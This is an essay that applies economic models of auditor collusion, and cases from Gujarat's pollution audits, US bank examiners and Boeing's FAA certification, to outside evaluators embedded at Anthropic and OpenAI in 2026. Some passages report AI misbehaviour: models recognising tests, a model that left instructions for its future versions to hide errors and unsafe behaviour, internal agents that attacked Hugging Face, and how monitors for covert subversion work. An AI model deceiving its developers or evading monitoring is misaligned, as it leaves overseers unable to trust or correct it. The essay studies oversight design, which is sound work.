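The manager's results depend on effort and on how easy the job is, and the owners cannot observe either. When the job is easy, the manager can do little and blame difficult conditions. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof that the job is easy, and can hide this proof but not forge it. The manager would pay the supervisor to hide it. The owners can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much to reveal the proof as the manager would pay to hide it. They can also change the manager's contract so that the manager gains less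 when the proof is hidden, although this makes the work less efficient.

Tirole's supervisor runs no risk of exposure, so the reward has to do all the work. With a penalty added, the supervisor stays honest when:

R + q × P ≥ k × B

R is the reward for reporting, q is the chance that somebody exposes a concealment, and P is the penalty if they do. On the right, B is what concealment is worth to the manager, and k is the share of B that the manager can pass on. Some value is lost because bribes must be secret and no court will enforce them. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) traces such losses to the supervisor's dislike of risk and finds that they vary with the stakes, so k is not really a constant.

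Suppose concealment is worth $100,000 to the manager, who can pass on half. The most the supervisor can get is $50,000. With no reward and a 10% chance of exposure, the penalty must be at least $500,000. The table shows how the necessary penalty changes:

| Chance of exposure | No reward | $20,000 reward | $40,000 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5,000,000 | $3,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 10% | $500,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
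| 50% | $100,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |

Few auditors could pay a $500,000 penalty. If an auditor can lose at most a job worth $150,000, a 10% chance of exposure deters only bribes below $15,000. To deter a $50,000 bribe, the owners would need to add a $35,000 reward for reporting bad news. That reward also gives the auditor a reason to exaggerate. Tirole avoids this problem by assuming that nobody can forge proof. That assumption is reasonable for a wrong account number, but not for an opinion that the AI agent is too risky.

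Punishing the manager more harshly can make the problem worse. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, point out that a manager who faces a larger punishment will offer a larger bribe to avoid it. If the manager in the example would also pay a $200,000 fine, silence is worth $300,000 to the manager, the bribe can reach $150,000, and the penalty needed to keep the auditor honest rises to $1.5 million. Kofman and Lawarree conclude that owners should not maximise deterrence, even if punishments can be unlimited and audits are free. They also find that auditors are useful only when the manager has a lot to lose and the auditors have good information.

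The owners may do better to tolerate some corruption, because they cannot tell which auditors are honest and must pay the reward for reporting problems to all of them. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, weigh this cost against the weaker deterrence when dishonest auditors take bribes. For example, suppose 100 auditors each find a problem, 10 of them would hide it for a bribe, and each concealment costs the owners $100,000. Paying every auditor $35,000 to report would cost $3.5 million and prevent $1 million in losses. But if the hidden problems endanger people outside the company, the owners' calculation leaves out most of the harm.

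The manager can also pay the supervisor not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish this from an agreement to misreport what the supervisor has found. They show that owners can ignore deals not to look when supervision costs little and is likely to produce information. Otherwise, owners need to check both that the supervisor did the work and that the report is accurate.

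### An inside and an outside auditor

Kofman and Lawarree (1993) also compared inside auditors, who cost nothing extra but may collude with the manager, with outside auditors, who are expensive but never collude. They worked out the best contract when owners can use both. In practice, outside auditors also usually know less about the business, which strengthens the case for keeping inside auditors.

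Suppose an outside audit costs $20,000. The owners could have an inside auditor review every department and an outsider re-check a random 10% of the clean reports. If the outsider always finds what the insider hid, the insider faces the 10% chance of exposure in the earlier example, at an average cost of $2,000 per clean report. If the outsider finds only half of the hidden problems, the owners must re-check 20% of the clean reports to keep the same chance of exposure, which raises the average cost to $4,000. An outsider who knows less than the insider can therefore still keep the insider honest, as long as the penalty is large enough.

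Outsiders can collude too. An outside auditor whom the department chooses and pays has much the same reasons as an employee to be lenient.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, India, where factories with high pollution potential have had to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

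The system already had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

Working with the state regulator, Duflo and colleagues tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left about half under the old arrangement. For the rest, they made four changes:

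- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit in the first year.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

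To see how far the ordinary audits were from the truth, the colleges also measured pollution at some of the plants in the old system near the end of the experiment:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

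Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% did. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported a suspicious number of readings just under the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one. Incentives therefore explain the change better than the auditors' character does. They also explain why a firm that has learned to be lenient could quickly become stricter.

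Pollution also fell. Six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others, mainly because of cleaner waste water. Some of this difference depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and the effect is about half as large after limiting the influence of the highest 1% of readings. The improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest reports changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them, since it often imposed its harshest penalties when pollution was more than ten times the limit but rarely did so for small violations.

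The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The changes also depend on each other. With random assignment alone, a plant could still bribe its auditor, and auditors could still win business by being known as lenient if re-checks were the only change. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, and warn that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude too.

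More oversight does not replace independent oversight. A related study by the same researchers tested more frequent government inspections. Their summary on Grantome describes the improvements as costly, since inspectors had to visit and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

Gujarat made random assignment of auditors part of its rules in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. India's national rules, issued in August 2025, also select auditors at random and forbid them to accept gifts or audit firms they have advised, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that audits will still need re-checks by regulators and pooled fees, so that factories do not pay their auditors directly.

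### Examiners inside banks

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) keep examiners permanently inside the largest American banks. The examiners are government employees whom the banks can't dismiss, so capture by payment should be less of a problem than in Gujarat.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks and were reluctant to speak up. One told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." An examiner can learn what colleagues consider normal in that time, before any career plan could take effect.

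Money seems to have influenced agencies more than the individuals within them. Washington Mutual, whose collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history, had a different regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2011 that the bank's fees supplied 12–15% of the agency's revenue, and that the agency's director had called the bank's chief executive his "largest constituent". Banks could also choose their regulator by changing their legal form, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did when it moved to the same agency in 2007.

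Over five years, the examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual, but the agency did not force the bank to correct them. Tirole's model fits this case poorly because it assumes that the owners act on whatever proof the supervisor gives them. Re-checks like those in Gujarat would not have helped, since the examiners' findings were largely right.

Examiners still missed things after the crisis. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on trades by a London office, although the OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank. The Senate subcommittee found that the bank had left important figures out of its reports and that the OCC had failed to notice and ask for them. The problem was that the OCC depended on the bank for information. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review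 that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough, partly because of a policy that had made supervision less assertive. That looks more like the Washington Mutual failure, though leaders who openly choose lighter supervision are not necessarily captured.

The evidence that the prospect of future jobs sways overseers is weaker. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied American banks that state and federal examiners supervised in turn on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. The difference seemed to come mostly from state examiners' concern for the local economy, and the researchers found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures, though a state examiner may be right to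 care about local borrowers.

Close supervision has benefits. Economists at the New York Fed compared similar banks, some of which received more of their supervisors' time because they were among the largest in their district. The banks that received more attention had safer loans and were no less profitable. Supervisors who know a bank well can tell an unusual trade from a routine one. Oversight should therefore keep supervisors close to the bank without making them dependent on it.

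### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft makers do much of its certification work. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff oversaw them. Under a system that began in 2009, Boeing selected and managed these employees.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of wrong data from a single sensor. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in September 2020 that several Boeing employees who had duties for the Federal Aviation Administration knew about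 this, but none told the agency.

Boeing controlled their pay and promotion, so it did not need to bribe them. In the formula, their reward for reporting was probably negative. If an employee expects to lose $30,000 in future pay by reporting a problem, and silence has a 10% chance of being exposed, the penalty for silence must be at least $300,000 to make reporting worthwhile, even without a bribe. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of these employees said they felt undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it.

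The FAA also depended on Boeing for information. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS and that the FAA left MCAS out of pilot training requirements as a result. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud. Better reports from Boeing's employees would not have stopped senior FAA managers from siding with Boeing against their own specialists, as they did, for example, over how to protect the rudder cable from engine debris.

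The FAA defended the arrangement by saying that nobody else could do the work. Its acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that using only government staff would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. He had an interest in defending the system, but his basic point is sound. The engineers who design a control system know where it is likely to fail, while a government inspector may need months to learn enough to ask the right questions. Flying had also become much safer over the decades that the arrangement had been in place.

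This is a good argument for using company engineers, but not for letting the company decide their pay or what they tell the regulator. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the people who do this work, forbids companies to interfere with them and protects their right to contact the FAA directly. In 2024 an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing's new structure was better but still made retaliation possible, including through salaries.

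In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates that each new aircraft needs before delivery, with Boeing's employees and FAA inspectors doing the work in alternate weeks. This resembles the combination of insider and outsider in Kofman and Lawarree's model. If Boeing's employees regularly find fewer faults than the inspectors, the FAA has a reason to look more closely.

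### Safeguards and their costs

For the payments company, these cases suggest five safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pay | Leniency to keep a contract or a salary | Higher fees, and somebody to run the fund |
| Rotation | Friendship and a gradually shared outlook | Each new overseer has to learn the system |
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient overseer | Some overseers will lack the right expertise |
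| Re-checks | False reports and skipped work | Paying twice for part of the work |
| Publication rights | Buried findings and inaction by superiors | Leaks of confidential or dangerous information |

Independent pay means the department under review has no say over the auditor's fee, bonus or renewal. In the Gujarat experiment, the central fund paid auditors nearly twice what factories had been paying, mostly because the fee covered work that auditors had been skipping. Pooling the money is not enough if one contributor dominates the pool, as Washington Mutual did.

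Rotation is the safeguard most likely to waste knowledge. If an auditor needs six months to understand the AI agent, learning takes up a quarter of a two-year term but only a tenth of a five-year term. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found in 2004 that fraudulent accounts were more common in the first three years after an American company hired a new auditor. Troubled companies may change auditors more often, which could explain part of this. Gujarat's three-year limit also did little good while factories still chose the next auditor. The company should rotate auditors every few years and have the old and new ones overlap, but not expect much from rotation alone.

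A related rule stops overseers from going straight to work for a company they oversaw. American law bars senior bank examiners from joining a bank within a year of leaving government if they oversaw it for at least two months of their last year there. Longer bans would make it harder to bribe examiners with job offers, but could also discourage skilled people from becoming examiners.

Random assignment works best when many people are qualified. If only three firms can audit the AI agent, each will probably audit the same department again soon, which gives it a reason to seem lenient. The company could widen the pool by pairing a technical specialist with a general auditor. Both would then have to agree before dropping a finding, although in experiments pairs have sometimes cheated more than individuals.

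Re-checks are probably the most useful of the five, because they directly raise the chance of exposure and also measure how bad the problem is. The people who do them should never compete for the auditors' ordinary work. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the measurements belonged to a different class of auditor and could not audit those plants themselves. The payments company could have a second team independently re-examine a random 10% of the cases the auditor passed, at the usual $40 each.

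These safeguards don't help if the auditor reports honestly and the owners do nothing, as happened with Washington Mutual. A right to publish lets the auditor take the finding to people who will act. The department must not be able to veto publication, or it can bury bad findings. The same applies to contracts between AI companies and their outside evaluators. But some findings are dangerous to publish immediately. Customers may withdraw their money if they learn that examiners have doubts about their bank, and a description of how to fool the payments agent would help forgers. The contract could let the company ask for specific details to be removed and for a delay of, say, 90 days to fix the problem, after which the auditor publishes the rest.

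## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. Most come from small non-profit groups, and the AI company decides which ones to let in, whereas a bank cannot choose the government examiners who work inside it. Anthropic and OpenAI both made agreements for embedded evaluators in 2026.

### What a test of the finished model misses

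Outside evaluators used to work mainly with models that were nearly ready for release. OpenAI gave outside groups early versions of GPT-5 to test for risks such as deception and skill at hacking. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure the results of such tests hold outside the test setting.

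Models can often recognise a test. Apollo Research (2026) concludes that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings.

A test before release may also come too late. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." The agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were running inside OpenAI, so a check at release would not have stopped them.

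Training records can show how a problem began. UA.News reported in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* that OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Tests of the finished model alone might have revealed a hidden error, but an evaluator with the training records could also look for what had rewarded the habit.

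Apollo's work at OpenAI is built around four claims about subversion, which here means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions:

| Claim to check | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|
| Training did not give the model a reason to subvert | Training data, rewards, and records of changes that staff made during the run |
| Demanding tests do not bring out subversion | The model and earlier saved versions of it |
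| Models have not attempted it in the company's own use | Records of internal use, including behaviour that monitors flagged |
| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it | The model's written reasoning and the monitoring system |

An outsider who has only the finished model can make some progress on the second claim and very little on the others.

The company's own staff could check all four, and Apollo Research concedes that developers know their own training runs better than an outsider would. It argues that spotting deception takes different skills from building models, and that those skills give no developer a competitive edge. An outside group can develop them and use them at several companies, but only if such assessments become normal practice. Apollo also argues that an outside evaluator can protect trade secrets by reading the sensitive material and publishing only the conclusion.

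An outside evaluator helps a company whose claims nobody believes. But readers still can't see the evidence, so they have to trust the evaluator instead of the company. Who pays the evaluator and who may edit the report therefore matter more than they would if the data were public.

### Three weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI tried the idea on a small scale before making any public commitment. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, it hosted one researcher from Redwood Research and one from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that has tested models for the large AI companies for years. CNA reports that the two could see OpenAI's internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on its devices, which never left the building.

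METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including the one that monitors its agents. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness next time. The pilot was an inexpensive and effective way for OpenAI to find faults, but a much weaker check on OpenAI, because readers of the summary could not tell what was missing.

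METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face attack that summer. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the original two days, they would have written their report without those transcripts. This is a good argument for evaluators who stay at a company, since those on a short visit have less chance to notice what the company has left out.

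### The September pledges and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed the idea but warned against leaving oversight to a few organisations.

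More than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on 18 September setting out minimum terms for outside evaluation, and the number of signatories later passed 200. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter says that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that the evaluator's reward should not depend on what it finds. The signatories also want evaluators to have broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

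The White House accord of 29 September is much vaguer. President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed one page of voluntary safety measures, which include working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. The accord does not specify how the reviews should work, so either a consultant's annual visit or a permanent team with full access could satisfy it. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but a company that ignores it faces no penalty beyond possible embarrassment.

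### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on the day the letter came out. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Faculty's tasks include red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave to expose its flaws. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

The choice conflicts with the letter. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That is significant commercial business on any ordinary reading. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation directly. It says the urgency of the work justifies this, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

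Accenture can afford a far larger team than a non-profit funded by donations, and it would survive the loss of one client. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. But Accenture also sells services together with Anthropic, so a damaging report could end the contract and hurt those sales. Anthropic could add a re-check like those in Gujarat by having an evaluator it does not pay repeat part of Faculty's work.

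METR could fill that role. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware, and tools and systems broadly comparable to those its own risk assessment teams use. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built.

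METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It does accept access to models and free use of them, which NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* says it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing payment does not fully answer his concern, since a shared outlook can also compromise an overseer's independence. But few people understand these systems, and an evaluator with no connection to any AI company may lack the expertise to assess them.

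### OpenAI's four evaluators

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and called the agreements a first phase. Depending on the task, the evaluators get some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training).

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce, another non-profit, will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI runs on a model's behaviour late in development, according to ITPro's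 *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Goodfire, by contrast, studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but outsiders may find it hard to see a company OpenAI might buy as an ordinary inspector.

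Mowshowitz considers all four good choices and credits OpenAI for acting without being forced to. He also concludes that the agreements fall short of what Altman pledged in September. OpenAI presents them as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which are much easier to meet.

### The terms compared

The pilot, METR's access at Anthropic and Apollo's agreement with OpenAI differ most in what the evaluators may tell the public:

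| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI (pilot) | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | One person from each | Six people | Six people |
| Access | Internal code and documents, on OpenAI's devices | Broadly what Anthropic's own risk teams have | Material on four agreed claims, for certain models and periods |
| Staff | Some technical staff | Anthropic promises evaluators can speak with staff | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
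| Publication | A broad summary | Assessments without prior approval | Two reports |
| Redaction | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose it | Limited to subjects such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect |

Anthropic's terms for METR are the closest to what both chief executives promised. Apollo's terms are narrower, but they cover a fixed list of claims, and each report must include the questions Apollo could not assess, so readers will see any gaps. An evaluator with a general right of access may publish an impressive report without mentioning what it did not examine.

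The narrow scope is still a serious limit. An evaluator often learns what to ask only after seeing something strange, which may be in a different model or outside the agreed period. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI applies that rule itself, so Apollo has to trust the reason it gives.

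### Who may talk to the evaluators

Staff often know things that aren't recorded in any file. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read its internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

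Letting a company approve interviewees in advance can defeat the purpose of the interviews. Suppose 200 people work on a training run and five of them know about a fault that appears in no log. Evaluators who interview 20 of the 200 at random have a 41% chance of reaching at least one of the five. With 100 interviews, the chance is 97%. But if the company picks the 20, the chance could be zero. This could happen by accident, for example if a manager nominates only senior staff and none of the five are senior.

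OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to talk to employees who are not on the list, and can ask OpenAI for a formal statement about something they heard informally. OpenAI has secrets to protect, and its engineers cannot spend all day answering questions. But it could protect its secrets without deciding who may speak to the evaluators, by binding them to confidentiality as it binds its own staff.

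A few weeks before it announced the four agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. It said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators.

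OpenAI disputed that account and said it remained committed to working with outside evaluators. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee who tells an evaluator too much may also break confidentiality rules. Outsiders can't judge without knowing what the three shared and what the rules allowed.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may make other employees more cautious. An employee who is unsure whether talking to an evaluator is allowed will probably avoid it, and evaluators will then hear less from the people who know most. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing a rule on what any employee may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows it.

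### Who controls the report

Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed editorial independence in September, but the details were harder to negotiate. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was for company employees to observe the evaluators at work, and another would have barred evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR has since reached agreements with both companies, so if the second proposal survives, it can apply only to individual staff.

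Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information removed from reports, not to approve their full text, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

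Anthropic's distinction is backwards in one respect, because a new evaluator needs protection from a veto more than METR does. A new evaluator has the least reputation and the most to lose from offending its host. It also makes more factual mistakes, which is a good reason to let the company comment on a draft, but Anthropic could keep the right to comment and give up the right to approve.

Removing only confidential information can still hide how dangerous a model is, because the facts that would help a competitor are sometimes the facts that show the danger. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic had this problem. METR had analysed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff, under a separate arrangement that predated the embedded programme. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much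 of the change to AI's help with the research. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates.

In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR was worried about. The argument about risk is fair, but Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep the details secret. An independent reader under a duty of confidentiality, such as a government scientist, could compare the redacted and unredacted versions and say publicly whether each redaction was justified.

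Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. If it doesn't and OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also makes it harder to report events that left no record, which are the ones interviews are most useful for uncovering.

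An evaluator may also soften a report without being told to. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after hearing from OpenAI. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction decisions took into account the risk that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". As long as a company can end the arrangement, even honest evaluators will have to consider how their reports might affect future access.

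### No power to halt

None of the agreements, as the companies and evaluators have described them, lets an evaluator stop a training run or block a release. Embedded evaluators can observe, question and report, but any stronger action depends on the company's managers, or on how the public and politicians respond once a report comes out.

Reports can take too long. Apollo's assessment lasts four months, and in that time a company may finish training a model and deploy it internally. Goodfire is perhaps the least independent of the four, but it can get problems fixed fastest because it reports to researchers who can change the training run.

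If evaluators could veto a very expensive training run, the company would have a strong reason to show them less. A small non-profit evaluator would come under heavy pressure each time it considered using its veto. Evaluators would also share the blame for every run they allowed. A more modest arrangement would require evaluators to report a few kinds of finding, agreed in advance, to the company's board the same day. One example is evidence that a model had switched off its own monitoring. The board would then have to pause the run or explain in writing why it had not, and the evaluators could publish the explanation.

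### What state audit laws could change

California and Illinois have new laws on audits of AI developers. Where a state makes an audit compulsory, a company cannot avoid outside review by letting a contract run out or never inviting evaluators. That would fix the main weakness of the agreements made in 2026, which all depend on the company's consent.

An audit differs from embedded evaluation, however. An auditor usually compares what a company did with a written standard. In AI safety that standard is often the company's own safety plan, so a company could pass by following a weak plan. An embedded evaluator can look for dangers that the plan omits. A law that requires only a periodic audit would also leave the disputed details, such as access to Slack and the choice of interviewees, to private contracts.

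Making an audit compulsory does not make the auditor independent. State-mandated audits of AI companies could prove as unreliable as Gujarat's original compulsory audits unless someone other than the company selects the auditor or re-checks the work.

The laws could also protect employees who talk to evaluators. Under SB 53, which California passed in 2025, developers of the most advanced models may not punish safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The list does not include outside evaluators, so an employee who takes the same concern to an embedded evaluator has less protection than one who goes to the attorney general, even though the evaluator may work in the same office and understand the problem better.

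California's attorney general has stronger tools than any evaluator. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that allegation yet. A court can order OpenAI to produce documents and can order employees to answer questions under oath, whether or not OpenAI has approved them for interview.
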